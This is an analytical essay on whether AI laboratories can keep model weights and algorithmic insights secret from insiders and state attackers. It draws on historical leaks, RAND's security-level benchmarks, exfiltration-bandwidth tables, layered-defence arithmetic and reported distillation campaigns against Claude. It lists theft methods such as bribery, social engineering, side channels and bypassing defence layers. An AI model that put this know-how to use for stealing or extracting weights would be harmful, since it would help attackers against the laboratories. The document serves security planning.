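Ultra was the British name for intelligence from broken enemy ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreakers' headquarters. Germany kept using Enigma until the end of the war, and most of the British public learned what had happened at Bletchley only in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*.

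At Grimes's lower rate of public disclosure, 9,000 people would have had a 35 per cent chance of keeping quiet from 1945 to 1974, compared with less than one in a billion at his higher rate. The Bletchley staff's rate was evidently much nearer the lower one, perhaps because they believed in what they had done and had signed the Official Secrets Act.

But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow, including some on German preparations for the Battle of Kursk. Moscow didn't tell anyone, and Ultra stayed secret from Germany throughout the war and from the British public for almost thirty years afterwards. The Soviet Union, however, knew about it while the codebreakers were still at work.

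In 2013, Snowden gave NSA files to journalists, and the leak immediately became public. As a systems administrator, he had access to many documents he had no need to read. For a secret stored as files, N, the number of people who share the secret, has to include everyone who can copy the files, even if they don't know what is in them. An AI laboratory that counted only its researchers would leave out the system administrators who can copy the weights.

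### How long official secrets last

The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, produced one of the few official estimates of how long classified information can be expected to stay unknown to potential enemies. Its task force, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz and including Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for "perhaps five years" on average, though elsewhere the report says classified information is unlikely to stay secure that long. The task force advised the Pentagon not to rely on more than one year of secrecy for vital information.

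If a secret lasts five years on average and the hazard is constant, the hazard rate is 0.2 per year. The secret would then have a 67 per cent chance of lasting two years, well short of the 80 per cent at the lower end of Greenblatt's criterion.

The task force called the five-year figure a guess and gave no data for it. It was also estimating the time until a potential enemy knew the information by any route, including independent discovery. It listed the discovery that an atomic bomb works among the secrets nobody could have kept, and noted that Britain and China soon built hydrogen bombs despite American and Soviet secrecy. If a rival trains an equally good model, the first laboratory has lost its lead, but nobody has stolen its weights. Five years is therefore probably too short as an estimate of the time until theft alone.

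The task force thought secrecy worked best for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and worst for basic research. It proposed cutting the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent, partly so that officials could guard the rest properly. By 1970, this group of Pentagon advisers was also recommending time limits of one to five years for most of what stayed classified.

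Peter Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argued that such periods were getting shorter. Swire, a law professor, had served on the group that reviewed American surveillance after Snowden. In a preview for Just Security, a website on national security law, he wrote that intelligence secrets which might once have lasted 25 years or more now often come out much sooner. He gave three reasons:

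- Computing makes secrets easier to piece together and leaks easier to spread. In 2004 the government could persuade the New York Times to hold back a story on wiretapping for more than a year, but it has no such influence over a website that posts the files directly.
- Intelligence agencies depend on technical staff who often distrust secrecy. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies considered Snowden a whistle-blower. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 per cent of its employees would.
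- Agencies now spy by breaking into systems that ordinary people use, which leaves traces, involves many private companies and gives insiders a reason to object.

Swire uses "half-life" figuratively and doesn't calculate one. His last reason applies only to surveillance, but his point about staff applies more widely, and others have made it too. Aldrich and Moran, in *Delayed Disclosure* (2019), describe many intelligence contractors as agnostic at best about the national security state. Schneier, in *Government Secrecy and the Generation Gap*, repeats the novelist Charles Stross's argument that agencies used to keep secrets by recruiting people young and giving them jobs for life. AI researchers often change employers, and many trained in a field that published nearly everything, so they resemble Snowden's generation more than Bletchley Park's.

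### Secrets missing from the record

Grimes acknowledges that fitting his model to exposed secrets might make p too high, since the data leave out secrets that were kept. He thinks his other cautious assumptions more than make up for this, but the effect can be large. Suppose many secrets each have a true hazard of 1 per cent a year. Within 30 years, about 26 per cent will come out, after an average of 14 years. A researcher who sees only those would estimate a hazard of 7 per cent a year, seven times the true rate.

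A few secrets that were kept do become known later. *Situational Awareness* describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that graphite would work in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist then made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. There was no published result to correct him, and the German programme turned to heavy water. The essay treats this as the decision that doomed the German bomb. That is a large claim to base on one measurement, but the secret did hold for as long as it was useful. The essay also mentions trading firms that keep their methods secret for years, even though an employee could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to eliminate the firm's advantage.

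The record also leaves out undetected thefts, which makes p look too low. No spies at Los Alamos were publicly known for the first five years after the war, and the number did not reach four until 2019. If a researcher finds only a quarter of the thefts, the true rate is four times the apparent one.

These two biases affect different kinds of disclosure, so they don't cancel out. Leaving out kept secrets mostly distorts estimates of how often people tell the public, while leaving out undetected thefts mostly distorts estimates of how often spies succeed. Nobody knows how large the second distortion is.

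### Bombs and root keys

Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* contrasts this discouraging record with two things that people have guarded well. One is nuclear weapons. Many people would like to destroy San Francisco or New York, he writes, but none has managed to steal a bomb and do it. He credits the billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years spent on security, and notes that the weapons must also be ready for use at any time, so their owners cannot simply bury them.

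The other is the root keys of the internet. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for these certificates, and each authority's guarantee ultimately relies on a root key, a secret number used for signing. Anyone who stole a root key could impersonate almost any website. Brundage says such keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet certificate authorities routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them.

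Thousands of people know that the bombs and keys exist, roughly how they work and often where they are, but very few can get access to them, so neither is an example of a secret that many people share. Spies gave away the design of the United States' atomic bomb in 1945. Fuchs could pass sketches to Harry Gold because he understood them, but he could not have given Gold a bomb, and nobody is known to have stolen one from the United States.

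Weights are closer to the bomb in this respect, because no one can memorise them, and a person who wants to leak them must first reach the file. The comparison still somewhat understates the laboratories' difficulty, because a stolen bomb would be missing from the inventory and a copied file wouldn't. Misuse of a stolen root key is also easier to notice, because the thief has to show forged certificates to other people's browsers, whereas a thief can run stolen weights in private. An authority can also keep its root key in one small device and use it rarely, while a popular model has to run on many machines all day.

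Even root keys have been less secure than the absence of known thefts suggests. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, used the company's own signing systems to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates without needing to take the keys. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo of RAND says that decades of trial and error have shown that people can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it, but that no comparable assurance exists for an AI model connected to the internet.

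A laboratory can choose how many people are able to reach the weights, since most of its work doesn't require direct access to the file. If 1,000 people can copy it, and they become thieves at the same rate as people at Los Alamos became spies, the hazard is 0.8 per year and the secret's half-life is about ten months. With 50 people, the hazard is 0.04 per year and the half-life is 17 years. An employee who loses access to the file no longer counts towards the number who share the secret, unless they have already taken a copy, whereas a scientist who leaves still knows the idea.

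Requiring two people to approve any access should also help. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the Snowden leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency began treating trusted insiders as a real threat. It now requires two authorised people to sign off on sensitive tasks and monitors its staff for unusual behaviour. If 50 people each had the Los Alamos chance of turning, independently of one another, the chance of two or more turning in the same year would be about 0.08 per cent.

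The true figure is probably higher, because people who turn often have something in common. Greenglass was the brother of Ethel Rosenberg, who was sentenced to death for espionage along with her husband Julius. According to a 2020 presentation by Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of the four spies there were very young soldiers. Shared loyalties like these matter little when a thief can act alone, but they can defeat a rule that relies on two people not both being corrupt. A laboratory would do better to pair people from different teams and keep changing the pairs.

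## Why a file of weights differs from an idea

The many-knowers argument assumes that anyone who knows a secret can disclose it, as was true of the atomic bomb's design. But an engineer can disclose a model's weights only by copying the file, because reciting a trillion of them at one a second would take almost 32,000 years.

N therefore includes only the people who can copy the model. That may be a few dozen, even if thousands of employees and millions of customers use it.

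The argument also assumes that one disclosure is enough. That is usually true of an idea, and even a hint may be enough. But a thief with limited access to a model's weights might get only part of the file. RAND says it is unclear whether 1 per cent of the weights would be of any real use, though it warns that this could change.

Neither point helps much against hackers who break in without an insider. To estimate that risk, a laboratory has to count the copies of the file and the machines and accounts that can access them.

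### Brundage's case for guarding the weights

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite Iran's serious efforts to secure it. He also concedes that no AI company could accept security measures that halved the speed of its research, and that American laboratories can't require security clearances for everyone because they depend on so many foreign citizens. But he thinks these are reasons not to try to protect everything, and that a laboratory could still protect its weights.

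His argument starts from their size, because a file of several terabytes takes time to move. (He says that writing down a trillion weights at one a second would take hundreds of thousands of years, but that would require at least six trillion of them.)

Brundage is right that almost nobody needs the file itself, since customers and most researchers can work through software that handles the weights for them. RAND agrees, but points out that many existing workflows give full access to the weights anyway, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside. A laboratory might therefore have to rebuild many of its tools to keep the weights from people who don't need them.

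Data can leave a data centre electronically only over its cables, and the laboratory can limit the cables' speed and monitor the traffic. Brundage imagines hardware and software at both ends of each cable that let through only approved kinds of query and response, up to a daily volume limit. Anything else would trigger a careful review. Moving the weights themselves would need several people's approval, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to steal them.

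He concludes that a laboratory could keep its model useful while making the weights very hard to extract. He wants theft to cost much more than recreating the model, which is relative security in the second sense. He offers this as a rough sketch, and he argues that it is feasible mainly by saying he has yet to see an argument that it's impossible and by citing the examples of nuclear weapons and root keys. Writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he noted that confidential computing, an important component, wasn't ready. In confidential computing, a chip keeps data protected from the rest of the machine even while working on it. By all accounts, he said, the available versions could not yet handle models of the size that companies sell.

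Brundage expects that some weights will always be worth guarding, such as those that cost billions of dollars to train or were trained on very sensitive data. One objection is that weights aren't worth this much trouble if a company such as China's DeepSeek can match an OpenAI model for a few million dollars. Brundage replies that DeepSeek's total costs were far higher.

### How long it takes to copy the file

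A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, fills a two-terabyte file. A link that carries one gigabit a second could send that file in about 4.4 hours. If a thief compressed the file, the transfer time would shrink in proportion. RAND advises laboratories to plan for a version with only four bits per weight, a quarter of the size here, and to assume that the file's effective size is a tenth of its actual size or less.

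The last two rows of the table use limits that RAND suggests. Its SL4 benchmark gives 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year as an example of a limit for all connections combined, enforced by hardware. An example in its SL3 benchmark allows 400 kilobytes an hour from a server on which researchers can run their own code. (RAND describes this as about 100 bits a second, but it is nearly 900.)

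| Speed of the link | Two-terabyte file | A tenth of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 5% of the full file a year (about 25 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 571 years | 57 years |

How much a slow link helps depends on how well the laboratory monitors transfers. Suppose monitoring has a 10 per cent chance each day of detecting the theft. A thief copying the full file would finish unnoticed 98 per cent of the time at one gigabit a second, 14 per cent of the time at ten megabits, and almost never at one megabit. If the daily chance of detection is only 0.1 per cent, the thief would finish unnoticed 83 per cent of the time even at one megabit.

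These figures apply only if the thief hasn't interfered with the monitoring. To guard against this, RAND's SL4 benchmark includes monitoring logs that the hardware stops anyone from editing. If a thief still stayed hidden, a delay of 185 days might not be enough, but twenty years probably would be, if only because the model would be obsolete by then.

The table also covers only theft over a cable. A thief could instead carry the file out on a portable drive, so Brundage wants guards at the data centre and several people watching anyone who goes near the chips. RAND's SL4 benchmark bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area.

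Small models get little protection from their size. A model with ten billion weights at four bits each takes up five gigabytes, which a one-megabit-per-second link could carry in about 11 hours. RAND warns that limiting outgoing data may no longer work as a defence if much smaller models become dangerous.

### The disputes over access and output

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some strongly maintained that no laboratory could secure its weights without an aggressive cut, to the low tens for example. Others thought a cut like that was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks safer interfaces would make the choice less painful, and its SL3 benchmark sets a different limit for each kind of access:

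- Up to 100 people can run any code they like on the weights, with a limit on how much output they get back.
- Up to 50 can work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave.
- Up to 20 can make copies.

Limiting each person's output protects the weights less as more people get access. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 approved researchers each have an account with a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. One researcher using the full quota to steal a two-terabyte file would need 167 years. Fifty working together, or a hacker who controlled all their accounts, would need 40 months, or ten months for the four-bit version. The example conflicts with RAND's suggestion that total output through such an interface stay below 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For this model that is 20 gigabytes, which two researchers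 could use up in ten months.

The experts argued more heatedly about whether to limit output at all. Some said limits were incredibly useful for preventing theft and need not significantly restrict legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND doesn't give their reasons, but the harm depends on the use, since a researcher may need only a few numbers from an experiment while a public service sends out text all day.

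RAND's 5 per cent limit allows a two-terabyte model 100 gigabytes of output a year, or about 800 tokens a second at four bytes of text per token. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second, the system can serve 16 customers at once. Calculating the limit from a tenth of the file's size, as RAND advises for SL3, would reduce that to one or two. The limit applies separately to each protected group of machines, so a laboratory could serve more customers by adding groups, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard.

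A strict limit therefore works much better for a model that a laboratory uses for its own research than for a popular product. For the product, the laboratory would have to rely more on controlling what kind of data can leave, as Brundage proposes, than on limiting the amount.

### Insights that fit in a conversation

Brundage expects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too costly, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. He can accept losing many of them because they are useful only to someone with the hardware to apply them, and because much of their value comes from producing better weights. He would still protect some for a time.

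Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They agree that algorithmic insights are much harder to contain than weights, but think that laboratories can substantially reduce the risk. Drawing on a workshop and interviews with twenty specialists, they identified 44 ways to get hold of insights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
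- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, such as bribery
- special access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers.

They took most of the 44 methods from RAND's earlier study of weights and added six specific to insights. One is elicitation, in which someone gets an employee to reveal an insight in conversation, perhaps without the employee realising it. Others include recruiting or questioning former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists considered human intelligence the most serious threat, and rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and misconfigured systems.

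Some of the most valuable insights are very short. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is a way for the model to work out which parts of a text are relevant to one another. Workshop participants thought an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A 300-word explanation is about two kilobytes, a billionth of the size of a two-terabyte file of weights, and no practical limit on output would stop it from leaking.

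Other insights are much bulkier. A complete training system may involve tens of thousands of lines of code, which few people could memorise. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Many engineers may also need to know a technique to use it. The many-knowers argument therefore applies to short insights almost unchanged.

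The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and at ISL2 staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 divides insights into formal compartments, bans personal devices from AI research and adds monitoring of staff for suspicious behaviour. ISL4 adds soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected insights, adds on-site living quarters and limits each person to one of the most sensitive compartments.

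Protecting insights interferes more with daily work than protecting weights, because a laboratory can confine its weights to a few guarded systems but can't do the same with what its staff know. The specialists disagreed about whether the top levels would be worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a laboratory might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target, which is close to Brundage's position.

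A stolen insight can be worth more than a stolen model because the thief can use it in several generations of models, but using it takes chips, data and skilled engineers. An insight makes it cheaper for a well-equipped rival to build an equivalent model, so the rival has less reason to steal one. A group that could afford to run a frontier model but not to train one would gain little from the insight and a great deal from the file of weights. Guarding the file also helps protect insights, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

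### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies a model's abilities without requiring access to its weights. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In its statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic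 to that model within 24 hours.

If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, 16.5 million answers would come to about 66 gigabytes of text, or only 3 per cent of a two-terabyte file of weights. RAND's 5 per cent limit would let that much out in eight months. A limit low enough to prevent theft of the weights would therefore do little to prevent distillation, which relies on the same kind of output that the company sells.

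Anthropic made larger claims in September. *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, a Free Press Journal article citing Bloomberg, reports that the company attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as its own and training on them. The companies it accused now included Alibaba, Zhipu and SenseTime.

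US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's request for comment, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

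Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports. In its February statement, Anthropic described its evidence, including matching IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies, but didn't publish the records. The evidence it described makes large-scale querying by Chinese laboratories plausible, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts or who was behind the queries.

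The evidence for how much the companies gained is weaker still. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement to support this. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

Some of the resulting models come close to the originals. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attracted attention in July 2026 because its results were near those of some of the most advanced models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, alleges that Moonshot used Claude without permission to develop it. Tom's Hardware judges that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's 2025 models weren't quite as capable as the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they were much cheaper. Moonshot and DeepSeek also do their own research, so these comparisons don't show how much of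 the performance came from distillation.

Anthropic now blocks suspicious accounts and has its models summarise their reasoning, so that anyone trying to copy them has less to train on. But developers can also buy logs of ordinary customers' conversations with a model, and access to these logs is much harder to cut off. Klein told CNBC that stopping distillation completely is very hard, but slowing it down is worth the effort.

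Distillation makes the weights less worth stealing. If a rival could use distillation to get a model nearly equal to the billion-dollar one for $100 million, it would pay the expected $200 million to steal the original only if the remaining difference in ability were worth another $100 million. The file would then be more secure in the relative sense, but its secrecy would also be worth less to the owner. Guarding the original does little about a dangerous ability that the copy already has, and Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

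Unlike someone who copies the model's abilities, a thief with the file can run the original at full strength without paying for any training. The file may also contain abilities that are blocked in the public service, and Brundage suggests that some attackers may need the actual weights because the underlying base model matters to them. If a laboratory keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders can't distil it because they can't query it. A rival who wants that model's abilities has to steal the weights or train an equivalent from its own research and any leaked insights.

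## Whether weights can be kept from the most capable states

A state that wants a rival's best model at full strength has to steal the file, and the most capable states have beaten careful defenders before. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the level meant to stop them, was "currently not possible". Others have called it unachievable, which can mean any of four things:

- No system could ever do it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed think so. So, very nearly, does jbash, a pseudonymous commenter who used to work in security.
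- No system connected to the internet can do it with the products now on sale. This was RAND's own position in 2024, and Sella Nevo said much the same to AI Frontiers a year later.
- No laboratory can do it before dangerous capabilities arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its safety policy, took this view in February 2026.
- No laboratory can do it without giving up most of its business. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of Anthropic's safety commitments, argues that it would take drastic measures that no company would choose.

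If no system could ever keep these states out, a laboratory might as well stop trying. The other three claims could all be true today and false in 2030, because they depend on which products exist, when the capabilities arrive and how much a laboratory will sacrifice for security.

### How RAND reached its judgement

RAND's methods chapter reports interviews with 32 experts, which matches the total of the groups RAND lists, but the report's conclusion says 31. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies. Six were government national security staff, who were probably the most likely to have seen a top-priority state operation from the inside.

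RAND compiled a list of 38 attack methods, in nine categories, from the interviews and published sources. Attackers have used the vast majority of them. The list also includes some methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few advanced ones that several experts vouched for but that lack public evidence.

The experts then judged how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company at SL1. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. RAND sent draft scores back for comment and held workshops where the experts could argue about them. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave no single number, so each score is a rough centre of opinion rather than an average. These are some of them:

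| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding an extra, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in the code that controls access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backdoors planted in products that control access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
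| Leverage over the organisation, for example through investment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

All five kinds of human intelligence score 5 for the most capable states. RAND thinks recruiting an employee is easier than people assume, because recruiters can lie about who they are. For example, an employee who wants AI research to slow down might hear about a scheme that seems to slow it, without ever learning that a foreign state was behind it.

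States can also make many attempts. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people would use less than 1 per cent of that workforce.

Eight of the methods score 1 for every class up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. (RAND gives the number as "about a dozen" in its summary.) A laboratory that had planned only for criminals might have no defence against these methods.

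The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but disagreed widely about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Two of the most disputed subjects were side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, and large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the maker. Much of the evidence on both is presumably classified, so the people who know most can't settle the dispute in public.

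SL3 would probably not be enough to keep weights from the most capable states. RAND lists serious breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. But defences probably do make a difference, because even the most capable states mount only a handful of OC5 operations, each of which can take years and cost up to $1 billion. They would hardly need to spend so much if defences had no effect.

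RAND warns that its scores may understate the threat, because states probably have methods that none of its experts knew about. The scores are also mostly based on a foreign thief working in secret. A laboratory would find it much harder to keep its weights from its own government if that government were prepared to use force or legal powers against it.

The public record of thefts doesn't settle much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, evidently not counting the LLaMA leak as a theft. We would expect the same finding whether the defences were working or states had stolen weights and kept quiet.

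### What the SL5 benchmark demands

RAND's SL5 benchmark gives a laboratory two ways to store its weights, one of which is on a completely isolated network. Training and any research that needs direct access to the weights would probably take place on this network. Several people must approve any data that leaves it, and the data must leave on encrypted media that each hold at most a hundredth of the weights. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month.

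A thief who used that whole allowance would need 40 months to remove a two-terabyte file. That allowance is surprisingly large, at 600 gigabytes a year, or six times what RAND's example of an SL4 limit would let out over the cables. The protection depends mainly on how well people check each item.

The other way is to adapt the hardware security module, a sealed device that holds a cryptographic key and uses it without revealing it. RAND wants a version that holds a whole model. It would answer queries and allow limited further training but have no function for reading out the weights, and its casing would resist physical attack. The benchmark specifies level 6 of FIPS 140-3, an American standard that has only four levels. RAND expects every copy in production to run inside such devices and considers them far more robust than anything else it proposes.

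However, RAND knew of no such device. It also left open how the devices would exchange data fast enough to run a large model, how a laboratory would load the weights onto more devices when demand rose, and how to stop someone from extracting weights bit by bit through the training function. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described hardware-enforced protection for weights as something that could help, and called securing them against top-tier adversaries "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

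The rest of the benchmark is a list of restrictions on people and machines:

- Armed guards protect the site at all times, and nobody works on the system alone, however senior.
- Staff inspect every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and bugs.
- Engineers remove or physically disable cameras, speakers and antennae, and mathematically verify the design of critical hardware.
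- The laboratory writes its own software or takes it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community.
- Executives and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection and help from counterintelligence.
- If someone loses a key, the data are gone for good. If the service breaks, it stays down until staff can fix it without plugging in an outside device.

RAND's measures include a storage device that nobody had built, and questions about how it would work were still unanswered. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's statement that it avoided measures that need novel research or might not be feasible. RAND's "not possible" means only that a laboratory could not buy the necessary products in 2024 and would probably need the government's help to put everything in place.

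### Eight layers and a way round them

The benchmark's last requirement is eight independent layers of security, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. A layer is independent if it would still hold after an attacker had defeated all the others. RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

RAND doesn't say how much protection the layers add, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose each layer lets through a share q of operations, and there are n layers. If the layers really are independent, the share that gets through all of them is qⁿ. Now suppose that in a share b of cases the attacker finds a single route that avoids every layer. The total share that succeeds is

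b + (1 − b)qⁿ.

The table assumes that each layer stops half of all operations.

| Layers | Operations that succeed, with no way round | With a way round in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 26.5% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 2.4% |

A route that bypasses the security layers makes little difference at SL3, but at SL5 it accounts for more than four-fifths of successful thefts, and no number of extra layers would bring the overall chance of theft below 2 per cent.

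Even quite weak layers can meet Greenblatt's criterion, which is an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority effort to steal the weights fails over two years. Eight independent layers that could not be bypassed would reach 80 per cent if each stopped only 18 per cent of such efforts, and 90 per cent if each stopped 25 per cent. Anyone who thinks a laboratory with eight layers would fail the test must therefore believe either that each layer would stop very few efforts or that a state could usually find a weakness the layers share.

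Attackers could get round the layers of defence in many ways. The same flawed chip might sit in several layers, or one executive might have authority over all of them. Someone might have left a copy of the weights on a machine outside the protected area. RAND points out that different kinds of attack can each reach the weights separately, and that spending more on defending against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. If each of its nine categories of attack independently offered a 2 per cent chance of a way round, the chance of at least one would be 17 per cent. That would use up most of the 20 per cent that Greenblatt's lower figure allows.

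### The case that no laboratory could do it

When Greenblatt proposed his criterion, jbash replied that no laboratory would meet it, with RAND's measures or any others, except by not creating the model. This was partly a misunderstanding, because jbash had taken "top three priority" to mean a priority of the whole Chinese state, ranking with its own survival and above taking Taiwan. Greenblatt explained that he meant the three highest-priority cyber attacks of the year. jbash accepted that this was a somewhat smaller threat, but still didn't think anyone could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against it for two years.

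One of jbash's reasons was that RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques, though jbash didn't name them. The other was that, in jbash's experience, clients would ask for a certain level of assurance and refuse once they heard what it required. They would then usually install something much weaker and call it equivalent. jbash expected laboratories to reject the isolation and supply-chain requirements in the same way, and saw signs of this in the benchmark itself, which limits rather than bans outside connections to the "completely isolated" network. The wording is indeed strange, since RAND allows such connections when production depends on them.

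The complaint about clients is plausible, but it concerns what companies are willing to do. It gives no reason to think that a laboratory that did everything on the list would fail. jbash bases that claim on a general judgement that states get the things they want most, and nobody has published evidence that would test this judgement.

The sabotage at Natanz, which Brundage also discusses, reached control computers with no internet connection, and RAND includes digital access to isolated networks among its 38 attack methods. But a thief would have to get terabytes of data out, whereas the attackers at Natanz only had to get a small program in. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this difference in their draft standard, which physically limits how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights, so that a thief who gets past every other defense still can't remove the file quickly.

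Habryka, who describes his background in security as amateur, argues that attackers have had the upper hand in computer security for decades and that practically no large IT project has ever been able to keep out states. He says he told Anthropic employees for years that the company could not meet its commitment to withstand state-backed hackers and would change the commitment first. Many told him to defer to the company's security chief. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, he considered himself proved right.

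His prediction was a good one. It shows that Anthropic was unwilling to make the sacrifices required, which fits his view that only drastic action would have worked, but it is much weaker evidence about whether drastic action would have succeeded. The track record of large IT projects is also a poor guide to an isolated system, since most of them exist to connect many people and machines, and few have been built without those connections. Root keys and nuclear weapons, Brundage's examples, have a much better record, but no laboratory uses its weights as sparingly as a certificate authority uses its root key.

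Habryka also worries about how false confidence affects strategy. When people told him that American laboratories had to beat China, he would answer that China would steal the weights of a really powerful model. They assumed that Anthropic's commitment made theft unlikely. If he is right about the security, winning the race might give a laboratory much less of a lead than it expects.

### Whether there is time

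Karnofsky said in February 2026 that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would call for protection against state-backed programmes. He saw no plausible path to that protection by early 2028 unless the company paused development, perhaps for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for example by deploying models only in very limited settings. He didn't think Anthropic should do this alone, because he didn't expect other developers to follow.

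He was defending a change he had spent about a year pushing for, and he stressed that the views were his own. But he had also been one of the people urging Anthropic to focus on protecting weights, and he said he had since learned how difficult that was against the strongest attackers. He thought that even stopping sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights had been unrealistic in the time available. RAND ranks insiders two classes below states' top-priority operations.

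Other estimates of the time needed are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that laboratories could make some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. In December 2026, sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. If both informal estimates are right, these two laboratories had advanced less than a full level in a year and a half and had yet to reach the two hardest levels, SL4 and SL5.

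Thiergart nevertheless thought it could be done. "I think we're probably about three years late, but it's not over yet," she said. Her task force is working on the slowest parts first. Buildings and chips have to be designed years before they are needed, and laboratories have to request security features before a chip is finished.

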